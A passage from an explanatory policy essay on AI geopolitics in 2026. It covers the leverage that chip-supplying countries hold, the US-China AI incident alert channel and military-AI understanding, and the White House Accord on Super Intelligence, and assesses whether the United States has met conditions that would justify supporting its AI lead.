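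An AI company can refuse a customer or write limits into its contracts. Amodei went further in November, promising that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he did not say there that it would stop if the American government misused its lead. A supplier may also lose track of what its product helps a government to do. Anthropic's model Claude reaches classified American networks through companies including Palantir, and The Decoder points out that Palantir also helps the US immigration authorities track down migrants. This doesn't fundamentally contradict Amodei's limits, but The Decoder raises the concern that his products could strengthen autocracy at home.

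Third countries probably have the strongest position, because a few of them control things that would take years to replace, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. China showed how effective this kind of pressure can be when it restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons, in response to American tariffs in 2025. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House was still negotiating at the September 2026 summit to get shipments back to "appropriate levels".

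Allies would find it harder to do the same, since Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. Most countries have nothing comparable to withhold. Kenya could refuse to host data centres or buy American models, but this would have little effect on the United States. Poorer countries would need to bargain as a group, or persuade a country with leverage to ask for conditions that also protect them.

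### What the United States had accepted by late 2026

The American government has accepted a few limits, nearly all of them weak, and has said it intends to stay ahead. In Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the summit later that week, the two countries adopted the alert channel and regular talks on AI. But according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

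Two months later, it was still publicly unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has also said he expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That could make everyone safer, but it doesn't give China or anyone else a way to contest what the United States does with its models.

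Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further when they met in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that both leaders agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This limits the leading state's own use of AI and, unlike Amodei's two absolute limits, protects foreigners. It extends a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, outsiders would find it very hard to verify, and a human who approves whatever the AI recommends would satisfy it. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other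 countries.

Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI.) The companies promised safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the Accord as voluntary and "morally binding", with room for legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the signing to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

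Independent audits are worth having, because no condition on AI can work unless someone outside the laboratories knows what is happening inside them. But the Accord consists of promises American companies made to their own government. It does not restrain that government, and it gives foreigners no standing to complain if a company breaks a promise.

| Condition | What the United States had accepted by early December 2026 |
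|---|---|
| A lead short of a decisive advantage | No upper limit; officials want to keep the lead and have tightened chip controls |
| Shared benefits | Talks with China on "risks and benefits", with no promise to share them |
| A voice for other states | Talks and an alert channel with China, without a vote or a veto |
| Limits on its own use of AI | Human involvement in major military operations, by Bessent's account |
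| A standing offer of cooperation | Continuing talks, but no published terms for shared control |

Countries other than China have gained even less from these arrangements. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, writes that the rest of the world has little say in how people build, test and govern AI. A hotline between Washington and Beijing may make a catastrophe less likely, which would benefit Kenyans as much as anyone, but it gives them no way to challenge either government.

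A conditional supporter therefore can't say that the United States has met the conditions. They could still support work such as protecting laboratories from theft, which does little to help a state dominate anyone. But they have reason not to help the United States gain a much larger lead now in the hope of negotiating the conditions later. Bessent says the American and Chinese leaders will meet again in Miami in mid-December, when the lead will still be a matter of months and other countries will still be able to refuse things that the United States needs.
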